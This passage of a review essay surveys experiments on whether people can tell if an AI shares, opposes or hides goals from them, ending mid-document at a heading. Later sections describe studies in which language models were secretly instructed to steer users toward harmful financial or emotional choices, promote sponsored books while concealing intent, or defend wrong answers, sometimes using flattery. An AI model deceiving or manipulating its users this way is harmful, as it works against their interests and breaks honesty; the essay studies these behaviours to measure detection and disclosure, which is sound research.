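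The user's average loss depends on how often the cost of studying the accounts is high. If that cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the average loss is 0.75 with the first AI and 2.18 with the second. The bias would have to fall to about 0.9 before this user did better than with no AI. Reducing the bias hurts the user only because it changes what the user does. If the user followed a fixed rule for when to delegate, even a foolish one, a less biased AI couldn't make them worse off.

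Self-projection leads to a similar paradox about people with unusual preferences. Suppose the AI now gives exactly what the average person would want, and two users want to give more than that, one by 1.6 and the other by 1.7. Both expect the AI to share 40% of their difference from the average. The first user expects a loss of 0.96², or 0.92, from delegating, and so delegates when the effort of studying the accounts would exceed that. The actual loss is then 1.6², or 2.56. The second user expects a loss of 1.02², or 1.04, and never delegates. The second user ends up better off, despite wanting something further from the AI's choice, because they expect enough disagreement to decide against delegating.

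Participants could not delegate in the experiment, so these harms are predictions of the theory. In the model, users also never learn from the results. That is plausible for a donation whose effects the donor never sees, but less so for an assistant that repeatedly books the wrong flight. On the other hand, participants perceived much less than half of GPT-4o's difference from people. A user who perceived only a fifth of an AI's bias would sometimes prefer the AI to their usual amount at any bias below 5, where the real loss is 25 times as large.

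### Generalizing from a model's answers

The participants in this experiment saw none of the chatbot's choices before predicting them, whereas most users have seen an AI do something and must guess what it will do next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. They focused on guesses about a model's ability, which is easier to score than its goals because each question has a correct answer.

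Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, on questions from 79 standard tests in subjects such as chemistry, law and logic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs where it would. This model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

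Vafa and colleagues then used this model of people's beliefs to score eight language models. A language model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. The researchers gave wrong answers more weight for users who need to be surer before relying on a model. For a user who would rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who needed 99% confidence, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The second result is weaker evidence because the scores are so close, and because the beliefs came from a statistical model, not directly from users.

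An example in the paper shows how a more capable model can do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who has tried both might give the first model only arithmetic and the second all their mathematics. Only the second model would then fail at some of its work. As in the charity example, the more capable system does more harm because the user trusts it with more tasks.

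The researchers also used chemistry questions and logic puzzles to compare how people generalize about models with how they generalize about other people. Participants did not know whether a given answer came from a person or a model. Their confidence tracked people's later answers better than it tracked the models', though only 15 people supplied the human answers. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) offers the explanation that people judge an AI by how hard a task is for humans. They treat failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence against the AI, even though it may do well on many other tasks. In MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about Vafa and colleagues' study, Rambachan suggested that people might get better at these judgments as they use language models more.

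A user could make the same kind of mistake about goals. In the sharing task with doubled gifts, GPT-4o gives up 64 of its user's 100 tokens so that a stranger can have 128. Someone who saw this would naturally expect it to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where giving up 10 of the user's tokens likewise gives someone else 20. But GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time in that game.

### Other games, personal agents and newer models

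That inconsistency also limits what we can infer about goals from He and colleagues' results. An average choice in one task may not reflect a lasting priority, for the reasons given in the section on systems without an explicit goal. GPT-4o also had no information about the user it was acting for, so a large gift could reflect a poor estimate of what that user wanted. The experiment is strong evidence that people mispredicted what GPT-4o would do, but weaker evidence that they misjudged its goals.

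People do not always expect an AI to act like a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. The share who chose zero, which is what perfectly rational players should choose, rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. Practice may explain some of the change, since the games against people came first.

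Both chatbots chose 50, so the students had expected too much strategic reasoning. He and colleagues' participants made the opposite mistake with GPT-4o, predicting 48.6 when it chose 24.1. The students' mistake cost them no money, because a player who chooses zero against two opponents at 50 makes the target 22.2, which is closer to zero than to 50, and wins. Someone who earned money this way could easily have felt that they understood the chatbots.

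GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect. He et al. accept that this could reduce anthropomorphic projection but think self-projection will last longer, because the slope does not depend on what the AI chooses. That seems right for any system that gives everyone the same answer. But if a system knows its users, they may be partly correct to expect it to choose as they would.

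*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested personalized agents of this kind on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 267 participants made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions describing their preferences. One agent received a participant's choices and another received the instructions. Each agent then had to choose as the participant would from 13 new pairs, and the participant chose from the same pairs. The agent with the past choices matched 74% of the participants' new choices, and the one with the instructions matched 71%. An agent given no information about the participant matched 65%, which means that much of the agreement did not come from personalization. Giving an agent two well-chosen past choices helped about as much as giving it the written instructions.

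Participants also picked which of their two agents should decide for them and guessed how many answers each would match. Most picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the agent that used their written instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent that used their past choices also expected it to do better, and on average it did, but by much less than they expected. Among participants whose agents did not tie, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from guessing. Ellis and Huang got similar results when they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4.

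This experiment compared two agents that were both meant to copy the user, so it was not a replication of He and colleagues' experiment. It shows that many people cannot tell which of two personalized agents is closer to their own preferences, even right after stating those preferences and acting on them. It doesn't establish whether people overestimate how far a current model agrees with them.

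## Experiments with systems that openly share or oppose the user's goals

In the last section's experiments, people had to guess what an AI would choose. Other researchers have told people a system's goals, or given them a good chance to notice those goals, and then measured whether people trust the system more when its goals match their own.

### Cruise control with the driver's priorities

In a 2012 experiment by Verberne, Ham and Midden, 57 participants ranked four driving goals: energy efficiency, speed, comfort and safety. They then read about an adaptive cruise control system, which accelerates and brakes for the driver. The system's ranking was either the same as the participant's or the exact reverse, and participants trusted the system more when it shared their ranking.

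This result is hard to interpret because safety was one of the goals. A driver who ranks safety first and reads that a car ranks it last may distrust the car because it sounds dangerous, rather than because its goals differ from theirs. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, therefore left safety out and asked 61 people to rank the other three goals. Each description of a system showed its ranking next to the participant's, so participants didn't have to infer whether the two matched.

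Average trust was 4.40 on a seven-point scale when the rankings matched and 3.95 when they were reversed, a difference of just under half a standard deviation. This is weak evidence on its own, because the difference was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test. The effect on acceptability was clearer. People rated the matching systems at 0.58 and the opposing ones at −0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2.

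Trust depended more on what the system did than on whether it shared the participant's goals. Each participant rated three versions, and trust averaged 4.78 for one that only advised the driver when to brake or accelerate, 4.10 for one that took over and explained what it was doing, and 3.65 for one that took over silently. The researchers found no significant interaction between the version and the goals. If the two effects are additive, people would trust an adviser with the opposite priorities more than a system that shared their priorities but took over silently.

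The systems in this follow-up existed only as descriptions, and no one drove a car. A participant who believed a system's description therefore could not be wrong about its goals.

### A robot whose priorities people had to work out

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had people work with a system without telling them its priorities. In a computer game, 24 students searched 40 sites for threats, trying to finish quickly and keep a soldier healthy. At each site, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and an intelligent agent recommended either using an armored robot for protection or going in without it. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points.

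The best choice depends on how someone weighs health against time. Bhat and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a person who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 units of health, and using the robot takes 10 units of time. Someone who gives health a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3 should use the robot when the probability of a threat is above about 43%, because 0.7 × 10 × (probability of a threat) is then more than 0.3 × 10. An agent that weights the two equally would not recommend the robot unless a threat was certain.

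Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the agent, and did not know which version they had. One version assumed that the student shared its weights. Another estimated the student's weights from their choices but still made recommendations based on its own. The third also estimated the student's weights, and adopted them as its own.

| | Assumed the student shared its weights | Estimated the student's weights but kept its own | Adopted the student's weights |
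|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Student's choice matched the recommendation (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Performance by the student's own priorities | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Trust rose only when the agent acted on the student's priorities; merely estimating them made little difference. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report on 12 students, found a similar pattern. The larger study probably extends the same data collection, so the earlier report does not count as a separate replication.

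The extra matches in the table are poor evidence that students relied on the agent more. Bhat and colleagues report that the students made very similar decisions in all three missions, so the third version had mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. Students felt they performed better with it, although the differences in actual performance could easily be due to chance. The researchers did not ask whether students thought the agent shared their priorities. Students may have trusted it because it kept agreeing with them, without forming any view of its goals.

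In the simulation, opposing priorities damaged trust only when threats were common. When threats are rare, a cautious person and a bold agent will usually both choose to go in unprotected, so their difference rarely shows. Trust was also low when the person and the agent were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities matched. The simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, so using the robot at a site with no threat looked like a waste of time. Real people may be more forgiving, but they could also see disagreement in a system that shares their priorities exactly.

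### Choosing whether to accept a partner's decision

People may trust a system without letting it decide for them. For *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, Lee (2024) asked 132 people to imagine that they were doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, relationship with the clinic and severity of condition. Participants' goals were to collect as many points as possible and to make the relationship total at least 10 points higher than the profit total. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point they fell short of this margin.

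After choosing their patients, participants met a fictional partner, either human or automated, who had chosen from the same list. They read how the partner usually prioritized profit and relationships, and saw its point totals but not which patients it had picked. They then kept their own selection or accepted the partner's. Of the 66 people whose partner met both goals, 39 accepted its selection, compared with none of the 66 whose partner missed the target.

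This is the largest effect in these studies, but it may have little to do with goals. The opposing partner's selection broke a rule and carried a heavy penalty, so anyone who could add up the points had reason to reject it. The matching partner's selection was the best possible under the rules, so we can't tell from this result whether people responded to the partner's goals or to the quality of its selection.

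The matching partner also shared the experimenter's goals, which were not always the participant's. Interviews afterwards showed that 42 participants (32%) had followed their own goals, and 38 of these had put the sickest patients first. Several said that severity should always come first in healthcare, so for them, a partner that followed the instructions perfectly had the wrong goal.

Among people with a matching partner, 24 accepted a human's selection and 15 accepted an automated one. Lee reports no significant difference, but the test compared only these two counts and left out the people who declined. If each group had 33 people, as the totals suggest, a standard test that includes those who declined gives a p-value of about 0.02. Some participants accepted the human's selection to spare the partner's feelings or help the partner's career, which suggests that people may delegate to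 a human for reasons that would not apply to a machine.

### Advisers with similar values

*Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (Li and Xu, 2025) reports two experiments in China on whose advice people want. In the first, 145 people read statements on social issues from two advisers, one conservative and one open to change. Half read that the advisers were AIs, and half read that they were human. Participants worked out which adviser was more like them, then said how willing they were to consult each one about dilemmas in finance, healthcare and hiring, and whose advice they would take.

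When the advisers were AIs, people preferred the one with more similar values, by 0.79 standard deviations for seeking advice and 0.85 for taking it. The effects for human advisers were about the same. In the second experiment, 116 people filled in a values questionnaire and saw charts comparing their answers with those of two advisers, so they no longer had to infer whose values were closer to their own. The preference for taking the more similar AI's advice was 1.63 standard deviations. Showing the similarity directly may have strengthened the effect, although the values and the dilemmas had also changed.

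In the second experiment, similarity mattered about as much for AI advisers as for human ones when the dilemma was about facts, but it mattered less for AIs when the dilemma was about values. Li and Xu worry that people may be less alert to an AI's values where those values matter most. Their explanation is that questions of value remind people that an AI has no real values. If so, people may be discounting the agreement shown in the chart because they do not believe it.

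All the advisers were imaginary, and participants never received any advice. Li and Xu also excluded anyone who picked the wrong adviser as the more similar one or gave contradictory answers. That is reasonable in a study of how agreement affects reliance, but a study of accuracy would need to count these errors. They excluded only six people across the two experiments, which suggests that the comparison was easy.

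Results are less clear when people have to judge agreement from the advice itself. When Park and colleagues' participants chose chatbots for new tasks, they no longer preferred the one that shared only their reasons. The gap between the two shifted by 12.9 percentage points in favor of the chatbot that shared both their reasons and their decision, leaving no clear favorite. People with stronger priorities were also more likely to reject all three chatbots. When the task was drafting a message to a friend, the third of participants with the strongest priorities rejected all three 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

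### Showing people an AI's values

Telling people that an AI has values can change how much they use it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions from an international survey of values. Those who saw the chart before thinking about their own values took 24% of their final text from the AI, compared with 36% for those who saw no chart. Reliance fell less in the other two groups that saw a chart, including one whose chart showed the participant's own answers beside the AI's.

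Among people who saw a chart, those whose answers differed more from the AI's relied on it less. This fits the other experiments, but the analysis did not account for country, and Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI while Americans took 18%. Most of the AI's suggestions were also neutral on the values in the chart, so a participant who relied on the AI less because of its view on religion, for example, was probably reacting to a disagreement that hardly affected its help.

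### What else changes people's impressions

People may also feel closer to a system for reasons unrelated to its goals. In another experiment by Verberne and colleagues, people played a game in which they could plan each of ten routes themselves or risk letting an animated character do it. The character copied some players' head movements a few seconds later, while for the rest it repeated the previous player's movements. Players whose movements were copied handed over more routes. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that people felt more similar to a chatbot when it was warmer, more competent or more empathetic, though raising these traits from medium to high added little.

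A person's own success can affect how benevolent a system seems. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyzed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The researchers had scripted the advice, so differences in how people fared with the same version of the robot came from their own decisions to follow or ignore it. Afterwards, participants rated the robot's benevolence on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "understands my goals in the mission".

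People who had made more correct decisions rated the robot higher, even after the analysis accounted for how often they had followed its advice. Each additional correct decision was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher in the first experiment (199 participants) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 participants, 45 decisions).

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's mood may have affected their ratings, or that people were more comfortable blaming the robot than themselves. Those who followed bad advice and died in the game may also have remembered that advice better. Whatever the reason, two people can work with the same robot and reach different conclusions about whether it acts in their interests.

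### Suspicion of generous systems

People can also suspect bad motives because a system offers them too much. Psychologists call the drawbacks that people imagine behind such offers *phantom costs*. In one earlier study, people were less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger when the stranger also offered them money to eat it. People have reacted similarly to a robot making the same offer.

In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and the price was either $29,900 or $5,000. The lower price made people suspect more strongly that the seller had a hidden agenda, by 1.34 points on a seven-point scale for Tim and 0.56 for Salesbot. It also made them more suspicious of the car and the dealership's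 manager.

People probably suspected Salesbot less because they thought it had less to gain. They rated its self-interest at 2.77 out of 7, compared with 5.28 for Tim. Suspicion reduced purchases, but the appeal of the lower price outweighed it. The odds of a purchase were 2.8 times as high at the lower price when Tim was selling and 7.5 times as high when Salesbot was.

The scenario did not specify whether the seller meant well, and a price of $5,000 for a $30,000 car is a good reason to be suspicious. So the experiment does not show that people were mistaken, but it suggests how they could misjudge a system that is on their side. For example, a shopping assistant might tell its user to cancel a subscription with the company that built the assistant. The user may look for a catch, such as a more expensive replacement, even though the assistant is only trying to save them money. Giving a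 reason might reduce this suspicion. In an earlier study that Lebrun and colleagues describe, people were less suspicious of a very cheap flight when they learned that its seats were uncomfortable.

### Separating the belief from the fact

Research on human relationships gives a reason to study perceived and actual agreement separately. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 results from 313 studies. Overall, attraction correlated with actual similarity at 0.47 and with perceived similarity at 0.39. But actual similarity predicted attraction mainly when people had not met or had interacted only briefly. In existing relationships it had no significant effect, while perceived similarity still predicted attraction. This may be partly because people who like each other assume they are alike.

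Someone who has used an AI assistant for a year may likewise believe that it shares their goals because they have come to like it, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Verberne and colleagues' participants, for example, read about a car they never drove, much like people judging a stranger from a description. People can also like a similar system without being more likely to follow it. In a study by Ruijten, cited in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), dominant people preferred a dominant restaurant-ranking system and submissive people preferred a submissive one, but matching the user's personality did not make the system more persuasive.

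There is fairly good evidence that people trust a system more, and are more willing to rely on it, when they think it shares their goals. Verberne and colleagues assigned matching or opposing goals at random, so what people read about the goals caused the difference in their ratings. Li and Xu found a similar preference when people chose between advisers. Some of this effect is nearly true by definition, since trusting a system partly means expecting it to help with one's goals. The evidence about real reliance is weaker, because most participants only imagined using the system, and the students in Bhat and colleagues' game may have agreed with the system's recommendations without relying on them.

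These experiments cannot show how well people detect shared goals that nobody has pointed out to them. When researchers announced a system's goals, either the system behaved as described or participants had only the description to go on. Separating the effects of description and behavior would require one car described as sharing the driver's priorities but programmed to follow the opposite ones, and another described as having the opposite priorities but programmed to follow the driver's. If drivers still trusted the first car more after several trips, that would suggest the description influenced them more than the driving did.

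Bhat and colleagues came closest to measuring how accurately people judge whether an agent shares their goals. They knew how the agent weighed health against time, and before each mission the students used a slider to show how they weighed the two themselves. If the students had also used the slider afterwards to estimate the agent's weights, the researchers could have compared that estimate with the agent's actual weights and the students' own.

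## Experiments with systems that hide a goal from the user

In Bhat and colleagues' game, students had to work out the priorities of an agent that did nothing to disguise them. The company behind a shopping assistant may have a reason to disguise its priorities, for example if it earns a commission on some products. To study such cases, researchers instruct a language model to steer people toward a particular choice, belief or wrong answer without telling them. Because the researchers set the goal, they can check users' beliefs about the system without first inferring its goal from its behavior.

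### Advisers that steer people toward harm

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people were given imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, one harmful option was a product that did not exist. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents and then rated the options again. The first agent tried to benefit the user. The second secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established manipulation techniques.

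In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral agent and in about 42% after talking to either manipulative one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent in these scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below that.

Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% rated the neutral agent helpful, compared with 86.8% for the manipulative agent and 78.9% for the manipulative agent with added techniques. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. But people can find an agent helpful without believing that it shares their goals, just as a buyer may find a salesperson helpful while knowing that the salesperson works on commission.

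Participants' own remarks are more direct evidence. Nobody asked them about the agent's motives, but some mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their feedback. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of people with the manipulative adviser did so, compared with 28.9% of those whose manipulative adviser used the added techniques and none of those with the neutral adviser. The difference between the two manipulative advisers could be chance, since the percentages fit groups of 38, which would mean 5 people and 11. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 8.1% and 9.7% for the two manipulative agents and 2.5% for the neutral one, and those differences could also be chance.

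### Hidden goals that suit the user

A hidden goal can be compatible with the user's. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful hidden goals with benign ones. Each of the 1,035 participants chose an everyday question on a topic such as finance or health and rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as getting the user to spend more. Others had a benign counterpart, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives, and the rest had no hidden goal.

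Models with harmful goals moved people's beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction. Models with benign goals moved them by −2.8 or −0.4 points, depending on whether the model had personal information about the user, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. Personal information did not reliably change the effect of harmful goals either. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already agreed with much of what the benign versions promoted, so they had little room to move. The result is therefore not evidence that people resist well-meaning assistants.

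To measure users' accuracy, researchers have to ask what users think the hidden goal is as well as whether they think there is one. In a benign version, for example, an assistant might have secret instructions to save the user money. A user who discovers that there are secret instructions and concludes that the assistant is working against them understands its goals less well than a user who notices nothing and assumes that it means well. But a test that gives credit for detecting a hidden goal would score the first user higher.

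Shen and colleagues asked participants to rate the assistant's intentions and how manipulative it was, but their analysis focused on changes in belief. Those changes measure the assistant's influence but don't show whether participants suspected it, because people can be swayed by an adviser they suspect.

The conversations did contain clues to the assistant's goal. Two trained annotators rated 17 of them for how far the assistant pursued a hidden goal, and the average rating was 4.54 out of 5 for assistants that had one and 1.42 for those that did not. The annotators agreed much less about which manipulative tactic the assistant was using in a given message. This suggests that a hidden goal shows more clearly over a whole conversation than in any one reply, although 17 conversations is a small sample. The annotators were also looking for a hidden goal, unlike the participants, who wanted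 advice.

### Choosing a sponsored book

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who chose at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

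Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. If they had, they listed the books they thought the system favored, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
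| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and conceal its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who talked to a chatbot with no instructions to persuade chose sponsored books about as often as people who used search, but instructing the chatbot to promote those books nearly tripled the rate. Detection scores were low mainly because most people noticed no bias. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored (0.223 × 0.801 is about 0.179). When the chatbot concealed its intent, 14.6% reported bias, but it also persuaded fewer people.

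The chatbots' methods may help explain why so few people noticed. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. A reader can't easily tell from a dull description whether the novel is dull or the chatbot left out its strengths.

It is less clear how much the chatbot's goal conflicted with the reader's. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book could suit a reader as well as any other. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted their book still wanted it, so failing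 to notice the promotion probably did them little harm, though a chatbot that promoted expensive loans in the same way could do far more.

### What labels and disclosures change

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without a warning or labels and 55.5% with both. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but labels and warnings may still have an effect, because the standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. Even a 12-point drop would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The two groups were also recruited separately, with the unlabeled version run in January 2026 and the labeled one in February.

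The detection score of 35.1% is surprising, because the researchers had told these participants that the chatbot would promote some books and had labeled those books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the way the chatbot argued. Some may also have felt that a disclosed promotion was not a bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

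*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more detailed disclosure. In the study, 488 participants asked an AI agent for advice on a topic of their choice. The agent always had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. After the agent's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply for them. They could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

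People without the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief that the agent was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. People without the disclosures also rated the agent's intentions more favorably, at an average of 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 for people with them. The disclosures lowered ratings of the agent's ethics and reliability more than ratings of its capability, so participants seem to have revised their view of what the agent was trying to do more than of how well it could do it.

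However, everyone in the study talked to the same manipulative agent, with no honest agent for comparison. Lower trust was therefore always the better answer, and an interface that made people suspicious of every chatbot would have looked just as successful. Suppose an honest agent would have scored 5.5 for good intentions without the interface. If it scored 5.4 with the interface, the gap between the honest and manipulative agents would have grown from about 0.5 points to 1.9, and people would have become better at telling them apart. If it scored 4.0, the gap would still be about 0.5, and people would only have become less trusting.

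Some of the distrust may have spread beyond the agent. After Smith and colleagues revealed the agent's goal to everyone, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the disclosures. General distrust can deprive people of useful help. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, participants switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to the neutral agent, a benefit they would have lost if a warning had led them to ignore the agent.

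The disclosures were also more accurate than a real product's could be. The agent planned its tactic and hidden goal before each reply, and the interface showed users what was in the plan. A company that wanted to protect people from someone else's chatbot would have only the chatbot's replies to go on. Two of the researchers independently labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and a language model used as a classifier barely agreed with either of them. An interface based on such a classifier would often flag honest replies, so its users would have to learn which warnings to ignore.

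### Telling intent from error

An assistant may give bad advice because it has a different goal from its user or because it is mistaken. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to such an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, an AI adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

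The third experiment was the hardest test for the adviser. Its 420 students included about 200 who talked with the AI, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. The last question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked with it, these are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

| | Told the right answer after each discussion | Never told |
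|---|---|---|
| AI had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| AI had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers became much more wary of the AI that had been wrong. Without that feedback, students followed it 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the AI that had been right, a difference that could be chance. People also seem to rely heavily on the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, paid online participants who disagreed with the AI in their first discussion adopted its answer 83% of the time, before they had any record to judge it by.

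Even with feedback, people could not tell why the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, 123 students rated two explanations for its incorrect statements, honest error and instructions to mislead, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI had been wrong in all four early discussions, they rated honest error 5.7 and instructions to mislead 5.9. When it had been right in all four, the ratings were 4.3 and 4.2. A bad record therefore made both explanations seem more likely, by similar amounts. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend, and it could have answered correctly.

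The students had some evidence of this. An assistant that guesses at random on two-choice questions will get four in a row wrong only one time in 16, so four wrong answers suggest that something other than chance is responsible. But the cause could be a common misconception, since people in a pretest got only 47% of these questions right. Wrong answers alone cannot show whether the assistant has a hidden goal or shares the misconception, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals and planning implies.

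A model does not always pursue the goal it is given. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in the first three experiments, sometimes conceded the right answer when it was supposed to defend a wrong one. It did so in 54% of such conversations about a puzzle involving a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. GPT-5, used in the fourth experiment, did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most. Users have fewer slips to notice when a model follows its instructions more reliably. Opening with flattery was also associated with the model's success, which is one reason to worry about sycophantic systems.

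### How the measure changes the rate

These studies differ in what they count as noticing a hidden goal, so their rates are not estimates of the same quantity.

| Study | What counted as noticing | When the system hid a goal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, finance | Mentioning an ulterior motive without being asked | 13.2%, or 28.9% with added techniques | 0% for the neutral adviser |
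| Salvi and colleagues | Answering yes to a question about bias | 22.3%, or 14.6% with concealment | About 12% for search |
| Salvi and colleagues | Naming the promoted books | 17.9%, or 9.5% with concealment | 2.9% for search |
| Smith and colleagues | Rating the agent's good intentions from 1 to 7 | 5.02 | 3.51 with disclosures |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Rating from 1 to 7 whether the AI had been told to mislead | 5.9 | 4.2 for the AI that had been right |

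Counting spontaneous remarks probably misses many people, because someone can notice a motive and not mention it. In Smith and colleagues' study, everyone in the group that saw disclosures had read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, yet only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4% disputed the content of its advice. People who disputed the advice may well have doubted the chatbot's motives too without saying so.

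Asking people directly about bias identifies some who would not have mentioned it, but it also alerts them that there may be something to find. In Salvi and colleagues' search group, the detection score implies that about 12% reported bias. Of the books these people named, 24.4% were sponsored, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. They were right that the search engine was biased, because it put sponsored books at the top, but most of them did not know what the bias was. Asking people to name the promoted books separates those who noticed the promotion from those who only suspected something, and it lowers the measured detection rate.

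Trust ratings have no clear cutoff for deciding who noticed the hidden goal. If people who noticed it rated the intentions of Smith and colleagues' agent at 2 and everyone else rated them at 6, an average of 5.02 would mean that about a quarter noticed. But if people rate any unfamiliar chatbot at about 5, perhaps nobody did. Without ratings of an honest agent for comparison, the average is consistent with both explanations.

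Students' behavior did not always match their ratings of the AI. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who had received feedback rated the always-wrong AI at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them adopted its answer in the last discussion. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong AI as more deceptive than other students rated the helpful one, but the two groups followed their AI about as often. A researcher who looked only at behavior would have concluded that the students noticed nothing. However, the second experiment found no reliable difference in perceived deceptiveness, so students' sensitivity to the deception may be weak.

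The best way to test whether people have identified a goal is to ask them what it is. Before revealing the truth, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought the assistant was trying to achieve, but treated the answers as exploratory rather than as a main outcome. Scoring these answers against the assistant's real instructions could distinguish participants who had identified the hidden goal from those who were just uneasy. If some participants talked to an honest assistant, the scores would also show how many of them wrongly thought it had a hidden goal.

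### Would people be more careful if more were at stake?

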